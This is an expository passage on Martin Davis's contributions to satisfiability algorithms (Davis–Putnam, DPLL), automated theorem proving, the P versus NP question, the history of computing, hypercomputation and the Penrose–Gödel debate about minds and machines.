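Davis and Putnam had missed the usual deadlines for summer funding in 1958, and someone suggested the National Security Agency, which Davis had never heard of. The agency was interested in the satisfiability problem but did not want a general theorem prover. Its staff warned Davis that the problem was very hard and doubted that two people could get far in one summer, but they agreed to pay if the two worked on nothing else. The agency also asked them not to acknowledge its support in their report.

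The report, which they finished that October, recommended putting formulas into conjunctive normal form. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause consists of literals joined by "or", and a formula in conjunctive normal form consists of clauses joined by "and". Paul Gilmore's theorem prover used the reverse arrangement, with "and" inside the groups and "or" between them. His form makes it easy to see whether a formula is satisfiable, but converting to it can make the formula far longer, because 20 clauses of two literals each can multiply out into more than a million groups. Conjunctive normal form does not directly show whether a formula is satisfiable, but it lets a prover add further instances just by adding clauses.

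### From elimination to splitting

The report contained four rules for simplifying a formula in this form:

- **One-literal rule.** If a clause consists of a single literal, make that literal true. Delete every clause that contains it, and delete its negation from the remaining clauses.
- **Pure-literal rule.** If a variable occurs only without negation, or only negated, give it the value that makes those occurrences true and delete the clauses that contain it.
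- **Elimination rule.** Combine each clause containing p with each clause containing ¬p ("not p"), by dropping p and ¬p and joining what is left with "or". Put the results in place of the original clauses.
- **Splitting rule.** Simplify the formula once with p true and once with p false. It is unsatisfiable exactly when both results are.

Davis later credited the elimination rule to a 1937 dissertation by A. Blake, and noted that Dunham, Fridshal and Sward had independently found the pure-literal and splitting rules in 1959.

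The method that Davis and Putnam, in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, published in 1960 uses the first three rules. Take the clauses

p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q, p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ ¬q,

where ∨ means "or". No clause has a single literal and both variables occur with both signs, so one has to eliminate a variable, say p. Combining p ∨ q with ¬p ∨ q gives q, and combining p ∨ ¬q with ¬p ∨ ¬q gives ¬q. The other two combinations give q ∨ ¬q, which is always true and can be ignored. That leaves q and ¬q, which contradict each other, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

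Davis and Putnam stressed that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of variables. But the formula may grow at each step. If p occurs in 10 clauses and ¬p in 10 others, eliminating p can replace those 20 clauses with 100, and the next elimination may have to start from those 100.

During Davis's year as a visitor at New York University, two graduate students, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, programmed the method for the university's IBM 704, but the growing formulas used too much memory. Davis, Logemann and Loveland therefore replaced elimination with splitting in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (1962). The resulting algorithm, DPLL, is named after them and Putnam.

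DPLL first sets p to true in the same four clauses. This satisfies p ∨ q and p ∨ ¬q and reduces the other two clauses to q and ¬q, a contradiction. It then goes back and sets p to false, which satisfies the two clauses containing ¬p and again leaves q and ¬q. Both cases fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Each case is smaller than the formula it came from, and the computer needs only one in fast memory. The program stored the other on magnetic tape and retrieved the most recently stored formula first. Splitting also often produces one-literal clauses, as it did here, and these allow further simplification. But the number of cases can double with every split, so DPLL may save memory but take a very long time to run.

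### Why the theorem prover failed

The new SAT methods were a great improvement on Gilmore's program, which had run for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without settling one short formula about two relations. Davis and Putnam settled it by hand in 30 minutes, and the 1962 program did it in under two minutes. Gilmore's program had got through only seven instances, while the new one generated about 60 before it found the contradiction. Calvert and colleagues point out that the improvement came from the propositional part, not from better treatment of quantifiers.

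But the program could not prove an elementary theorem about groups, that a left inverse is also a right inverse. Write P(x, y, z) for x·y = z, e for the identity and I(x) for the left inverse of x. The axioms include:

1. P(e, x, x)
2. P(I(x), x, e)
3. If P(y, z, v), P(x, v, w) and P(x, y, u), then P(u, z, w).

Axiom 3 is half of the associative law. To prove the theorem, one supposes that P(s, I(s), e) is false for some element s. Seven clauses are then enough for a contradiction, and the one-literal rule finds it easily. The difficulty is in generating the right seven. One of them requires the following substitution in axiom 3:

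x = I(I(s)), y = e, z = I(s), u = s, v = I(s), w = e

The program numbered the terms e, s, I(s), I(e), I(I(s)) and so on, and went through all combinations of six numbers in order of their sum. It needed to generate at least 3,003 instances to find a proof, but it ran out of memory after about 1,300. For another theorem, rearranging the input clauses changed the number of instances needed from 500 to 5,000.

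Davis and Putnam had thought that SAT was the main obstacle to proving theorems by computer. Davis later called this "in retrospect rather naive".

The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz suggested in 1960 that a program should leave the variables open until it can work out which substitutions would be useful. His method still produced enormous formulas, because it used the same normal form as Gilmore's. In April 1962 Davis proposed combining Prawitz's idea with the Davis–Putnam rules. A clause containing a literal whose negation appears nowhere else cannot help to produce a contradiction, so the pure-literal rule deletes it. A program can therefore restrict its search to linked sets of clauses, in which every literal has its negation in some other clause.

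For the group theorem, three matches find a substitution that lay beyond the first 3,003 combinations. To contradict the assumption about s, P(u, z, w) in axiom 3 must match P(s, I(s), e), so u = s, z = I(s) and w = e. Matching P(y, z, v) with axiom 1 then gives y = e and v = I(s), and matching P(x, v, w) with axiom 2 gives x = I(I(s)).

Doug McIlroy programmed this linked-conjunct method at Bell Labs, where Davis was a consultant. The program found the matches by what is now called unification, which looks for a substitution that makes two expressions identical. A journal accepted a paper on the work subject to minor changes, but nobody made them and the paper never appeared. In 1965 J. Alan Robinson published resolution, which merges unification with the elimination rule and needs no separate SAT test. It soon became far better known than Davis's method, though it too could generate thousands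 of clauses without reaching a proof. Davis believed that many people had built on his proposal without knowing it. Robinson, however, had discussed it in a 1963 paper, where he found it unclear how Davis meant to proceed.

### Obvious steps

In the late 1970s Davis worked for a month at John McCarthy's artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford. He used a proof checker, a program to which a person supplies each step of a proof, to prove the pigeonhole principle from the axioms of set theory. (If there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons.) He enjoyed the work but was annoyed at having to spell out obvious inferences.

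He therefore proposed calling an inference obvious if one can derive the contradiction using at most one instance of each clause. A Stanford undergraduate reused the code of the linked-conjunct prover to fill in such steps automatically, and Davis found that this cut his proof to a tenth of its length. The definition is stricter than everyday usage. If a < b, b < c and c < d, most people would call a < d obvious, but deriving it from the rule "if x < y and y < z, then x < z" takes two instances of the rule.

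### SAT solvers and the question of P and NP

DPLL has outlasted the theorem prover it was written for. In 2025, De Mol and colleagues still placed it at the core of fast SAT solvers. These programs keep the one-literal rule, splitting and backtracking. Their most important addition, from the 1990s, is clause learning. When a series of guesses fails, the solver works out which guesses caused the failure and adds a clause that rules out that combination. In the example above, p = true fails because of ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q, and combining these gives the new clause ¬p. So solvers again combine clauses, as the elimination rule did, but selectively. Many also eliminate some variables before searching, provided the formula does not grow too much.

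Even so, every known algorithm for SAT takes exponential time on some formulas. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning at most about nᵏ steps for inputs of length n, for some fixed k. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT belongs to NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether given values make a formula true. It is also NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

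Most experts believe that P and NP are different. In a 2021 interview with Communications of the ACM, Davis said he would bet "50-50". He agreed that NP-complete problems are hard and did not expect anyone to find a fast algorithm for them, but he objected to equating "polynomial-time" with "fast". In an example from Calvert and colleagues, an algorithm that takes n²⁷ steps would need some 30 billion years for an input of length 10 at a billion steps per second. Conversely, the simplex method for optimization takes exponential time in the worst case but often beats polynomial-time methods in practice. Davis also recalled that Hilbert's tenth problem had shown that mathematicians have no intuition about polynomials of high degree. In 2008 he had said that if he were young, he would look for a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT without expecting it to be a good one.

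The usual reply is that researchers have studied thousands of NP-complete problems, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would prove that P = NP, yet nobody has found one. Also, when a natural problem turns out to be in P, the exponent is usually small or soon comes down, so an algorithm of the kind Davis imagined would be unusual. This is real evidence, but it comes from algorithms people have found, and Davis was asking about one that might be too complicated for anyone to think of. His argument weakens the case that P and NP differ without giving much reason to think they are equal. The question is still open as of December 2026.

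## Davis on the origin of computers, hypercomputation and the mind

Davis also became a historian through his work on computer proofs. In February 1979, a hundred years after Gottlob Frege published the first system of logic with rules for "for every" and "there exists", a conference on automated deduction met in Austin. The organizers invited Davis to give a lecture putting their field in historical context. He later wrote that this "fundamentally changed the direction of my work". He became fascinated by how logicians' ideas, some centuries old, had ended up in software and hardware.

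### The logicians and the first computers

Davis had already edited *The Undecidable* (1965), a collection of seventeen papers by Gödel, Church, Turing, Post, Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser. Two had never been published, including Post's account of how he had anticipated the results of the 1930s. Post had submitted it to the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1941, but the editor, Hermann Weyl, replied that the journal was "no place for historical accounts", and Post published only a shortened version with the main theorem. Davis later edited Post's collected works, finishing in 1993.

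The other unpublished text was a set of lectures that Gödel gave at Princeton in 1934. They contain a definition of the recursive functions, which turned out to include everything a Turing machine can compute. In "Why Gödel Didn't Have Church's Thesis" (1982), Davis examined why Gödel did not claim that his definition covered every calculable function, as Church soon did with his own. Davis used letters and other documents to reconstruct Gödel's doubts, and distinguished the theses that Church, Gödel, Kleene, Post and Turing had each put forward. De Mol and colleagues call the paper a classic, but add that Wilfried Sieg, who had access to more documents, later found that Church had also hesitated at first.

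Davis wrote *The Universal Computer* (2000) for general readers. Its working title was *Leibniz's Dream*, after Gottfried Leibniz's seventeenth-century hope for a universal symbolic language in which people could reason by calculating. Davis follows this idea through nineteenth-century logic to Gödel and Turing, and argues that it led to the modern computer. In the introduction he warns that the achievements of engineers make it easy "to overlook the logicians whose ideas made it all possible". The book came out again in 2001 as *Engines of Logic*, and Davis revised it in 2012 and 2018.

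Davis's case depends on Turing's universal machine, which reads another machine's program from the same tape as its data. He did not think earlier inventors had seen how much a single machine could do. In an interview with the website Simply Charly, he recalled Charles Babbage's remark that his "analytic engine" could do anything except compose country dances. Babbage assumed that a calculating device could not compose, but the machines Turing imagined can readily do so. Davis also said that John von Neumann, whose designs most early computers followed, had done nothing comparable to Turing's abstract model.

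Historians have objected that this does not show how anyone came to build a computer. Michael Mahoney emphasized other contributions to computing as early as 1988, and Edgar Daylight criticized Davis's account directly in "A Turing Tale" (2014). In 2018 De Mol, Maarten Bullynck and Daylight argued that people began to treat the Turing machine as a model of modern computers only in the early 1950s, when several computers were already running. According to De Mol and colleagues, most historians agree that Turing was at best one of many contributors. De Mol has taken a side in this dispute, but her coauthors on that statement include Sieg and Weyuker, who both wrote with Davis.

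Davis's own memoir supports the critics. In 1951 he knew Turing's theory as well as almost anyone, but it took a remark from Edward Moore after class for him to connect it with real computers. He then learned to program from reports by von Neumann and Herman Goldstine. He learned only many years later that Turing had made the connection long before him. In 1952 he worked in the same building as the ENIAC, a room-sized vacuum-tube computer from 1945 whose builders had not needed Turing's theory.

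Still, Davis's ignorance in 1951 is not evidence of what Turing knew. In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that computers such as the ACE, which he had designed, were practical versions of his universal machine. Von Neumann's influence is harder to trace to logic, since his 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC does not mention Turing. Davis was right that Turing's theory explains why a single machine can serve every purpose, and Turing clearly designed the ACE with this in mind. But the evidence that logicians "made it all possible" is much weaker for the other early computers. In Davis's defence, hardly any other historical work on the subject existed when he began writing.

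### Machines that would outdo Turing's

Hypercomputation is the proposed computation of things that no Turing machine can compute, such as the halting set H. Davis considered the possibility in *Computability and Unsolvability*, in a passage reproduced in the course slides *Automata and Formal Languages*. He asked how anyone could rule out that an extraterrestrial visitor might one day present us with a device that computes an uncomputable function, but he thought there were "fairly convincing reasons for believing that this will never happen". By the end of the century, several researchers thought they knew how such a device could work, and Davis became their best-known critic, according to *Practical Intractability* (2012).

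Hava Siegelmann's proposal used neural networks, which pass numbers between simple units and multiply them by fixed weights on the way. If all the weights are rational numbers, these networks can do only what Turing machines do. If the weights can be any real numbers, the networks can decide every set of natural numbers, including H. A simplified example shows how. Let

w = 0.h₀h₁h₂h₃…

where the digit hₑ is 1 if machine e halts on input e, and 0 if it does not. A network with the weight w can multiply by 10 again and again, removing one digit each time, until it gets to hₑ. It has then found out whether e belongs to H.

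Davis replied that the network had been given the answers. No algorithm can compute the digits of w, and the network's output is uncomputable because this weight is. Calvert and colleagues explain that he saw this as a consequence of Turing's observation that a Turing machine with a suitable oracle can decide any set. An irrational weight is not enough. A network with the weight π gains nothing, because an ordinary program can calculate as many digits of π as the network needs.

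Davis argued that even if nature contains a quantity equal to w, no scientific observation can give anyone a real number with full precision. A measurement accurate to twenty digits provides twenty answers about H, which an ordinary program could store in a table.

Turing machines are also unrealistic, since they have unlimited tape. Davis himself stressed that every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, which makes it much weaker than a Turing machine. But anyone can add blank tape to a machine without knowing what it will compute, while adding correct digits to w requires already knowing the answers.

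In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), his introduction to a journal issue on hypercomputation, Davis also argued that even if someone had a hypercomputer, nobody could verify that it was one. People would only ever see finitely many of its outputs, and an ordinary computer could have produced those. If the device reported that a certain program never halts, running the program could not confirm this, however long it ran.

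This argument seems too strong. Nobody has checked every sum a pocket calculator can do either, but people trust it because they understand how it works. If a well-tested physical theory implied that some process decides H, that would be a good reason to believe that the process does so, though not a proof.

The philosopher Jack Copeland defended hypercomputation on historical grounds in *The Broad Conception of Computation*. He argued that Turing never claimed that Turing machines can compute everything that any machine can, and that the widespread belief that he did has misled philosophers of mind. Copeland has a point, since Turing's 1936 paper analyses what a person can calculate by following fixed rules, with finitely many symbols and finitely many states of mind. Davis argued that the supposed hypercomputers exceed Turing's limit only because they violate these finiteness conditions,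 and he was willing to consider a broader notion of computation as long as people were clear about the change. Turing's oracles give Copeland's argument little support, because Turing wrote when he introduced them in 1939 that an oracle "cannot be a machine".

Some proposals for hypercomputation don't use uncomputable inputs. One is a computer that takes half a minute for its first step, a quarter of a minute for its second, and so on. After one minute it would have completed infinitely many steps, so it could report whether a given program ever halted. Davis's objection to Siegelmann does not apply here, but physics may not allow such a computer. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* concludes that it is impossible in the actual world.

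Davis also thought that the success of ordinary computers makes any more general form of computation "extremely doubtful". *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* calls this a hard position to maintain, and repeats Philip Welch's remark that logical proofs against hypercomputation may be like proofs that fairies are logically impossible. But Davis did not claim to have such a proof. He wrote that "of course" one could not "utterly exclude" some new development that would physically realize an uncomputable quantity. Nobody has built a hypercomputer so far. When a colleague recommended a survey of hypercomputers to a mailing list, Davis (2004), in *Computing more than the Turing machine*, answered that he strongly disagreed with all of it, and pointed out that the book containing his own paper also had articles on the opposite side.

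### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that conscious thought depends on physical processes in the brain that no algorithm can simulate. He suspected that these processes lie in the gap between quantum and classical physics. Much of his case rests on Gödel's theorem. For any formal system that mathematicians might use, Gödel constructed a sentence that the system cannot prove but that mathematicians can see is true. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not algorithmic.

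In 1990 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a summary of Penrose's book (Penrose 1990) with 37 commentaries. Davis's commentary, "Is mathematical insight algorithmic?", called Penrose's argument "deeply flawed". He restated Gödel's theorem using the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem: there is an algorithm that, given any consistent set of axioms, produces a polynomial equation that has no integer solutions, although the axioms cannot prove this. A computer can therefore find the unprovable sentence, so finding it takes no insight.

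If insight plays any role, it must be in seeing that the axioms are consistent, since otherwise there is no reason to believe that P = 0 has no solutions. Davis pointed out that insight has a poor record here. The great logicians Frege, Church, Rosser and W. V. Quine all proposed serious systems that turned out to be inconsistent.

How sure one can be that a set of axioms is consistent depends on the axioms. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the elementary axioms for the natural numbers, by unproblematic methods that go beyond those axioms. Most would also trust the standard axioms of set theory, but this confidence grew over almost a century and did not come from a sudden insight. Most experts are very cautious about adding stronger axioms about very large infinite sets. Davis thought that mathematicians accept new axioms much as physicists accept new theories.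 He concluded that people could reasonably disagree about whether that process is algorithmic, but that Gödel's theorem has "nothing decisive to contribute to the discussion".

Penrose replied that Davis and the other critics had missed his point. He argued that a mathematician who relies on a system F to prove theorems already trusts it, and must therefore also accept its Gödel sentence G(F), which F cannot prove. He was not claiming that anyone can see whether a particular F is consistent. One could program a computer to add such sentences automatically, but this only gives a larger system F*, which has its own Gödel sentence. As for Davis's algorithm, Penrose answered that it had taken insight, some of it Davis's, to discover that its equations express consistency.

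A system F with enough arithmetic can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but it cannot prove that F is consistent. A computer running F can therefore follow the mathematician's reasoning up to the point where the mathematician trusts that F is consistent. Penrose and Davis disagreed about whether this trust comes from some other algorithm.

Penrose's argument does show that mathematicians cannot be using an algorithm that they know to be sound and that produces everything they can know. He admitted that they might be using one whose soundness they cannot know, but he thought this "exceedingly unlikely" because mathematicians build their proofs from simple, obvious steps and, as a community, make very few lasting mistakes. He also could not see how natural selection would have produced such a complicated algorithm for abstract mathematics. Whether or not these reasons are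 good, they concern psychology and evolution and do not follow from Gödel's theorem, so Davis's conclusion still holds.

Davis answered Penrose again in 1993, in "How subtle is Gödel's theorem?". Both of his replies came before Penrose's second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in "Minds, Machines, and Mathematics", found two separate arguments from Gödel's theorem in the book. He thought the second was more interesting and that most people had ignored it.

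Gödel was more careful than Penrose. In December 1951 Davis heard Gödel lecture in Providence on the philosophical consequences of his theorems, and the "audacious ideas" stayed with Davis for the rest of his life. Gödel argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are Diophantine problems that people can never solve. He believed the first, but as Koellner points out, he did not claim that his theorems imply it.

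### Fallible knowledge and thinking machines

Davis was a mechanist. He believed that human brains are subject to incompleteness just as computers are. He was sure that brains execute some algorithms, and he thought the simplest hypothesis was that they do nothing else, but he did not claim to know this or think that Gödel's theorem proved it.

In his reply, Penrose described Davis as a mathematician "of a formalist disposition", meaning someone who sees mathematics as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Davis's essay "Pragmatic Platonism" (2012) shows that this was wrong. He wrote there that mathematicians explore "simple austere worlds" and obtain apparently reliable and objective information about them. Their ability to do this is an empirical fact, so he thought they should give up any illusion that their knowledge is certain. He would be very sceptical of a proof that Peano arithmetic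 is inconsistent, or that some huge number is not a sum of four squares, but he would not say he *knew* the proof was wrong.

This goes further than his 1990 reply to Penrose, where he treated the consistency of Peano arithmetic as something we can be confident about and expressed doubts only about stronger systems. If even the consistency of arithmetic is uncertain, mathematicians can never be certain of a Gödel sentence whose truth depends on their axioms being consistent. A computer that makes and corrects mistakes might be in much the same position.

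Davis returned to machine intelligence late in life. His 2012 lecture "Universality is ubiquitous" discussed universal machines as an abstraction, in physical devices and in nature, and their connection to artificial intelligence. He added material on machine learning to the 2018 edition of *The Universal Computer*. In his 2021 interview with Communications of the ACM, he said he had been sceptical of neural networks for many years because he saw them as just another model with no particular virtue. Their success at Go showed him that his intuition had been "totally wrong". He did not find this success very mysterious, though, because he said the networks improve by successive approximation, like a pianist who practises for hours a day while a teacher points out tiny errors.

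The interviewer, Allyn Jackson, asked whether the rapid growth of AI was good or something to fear. Davis instead discussed whether an automaton could do everything people do, and gave no opinion on the dangers. If the brain works by executing algorithms, he said, then "of course" people will be able to make computers that do the same. He thought the computer scientist Moshe Vardi might be a little over-optimistic in expecting this within a generation.

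Davis noted that neural networks did not come up with new ideas, but he suspected that human creativity was "more of the same, at another level" and did not need a different technology. When Jackson asked about Mozart, Davis said that computers had not composed anything he would like to listen to, but he knew of no reason why it should be impossible. Gödel would have disagreed, since he believed that the mind uses the brain and is not produced by it. Davis thought that one could still coherently hold this view, given how little neuroscientists knew.
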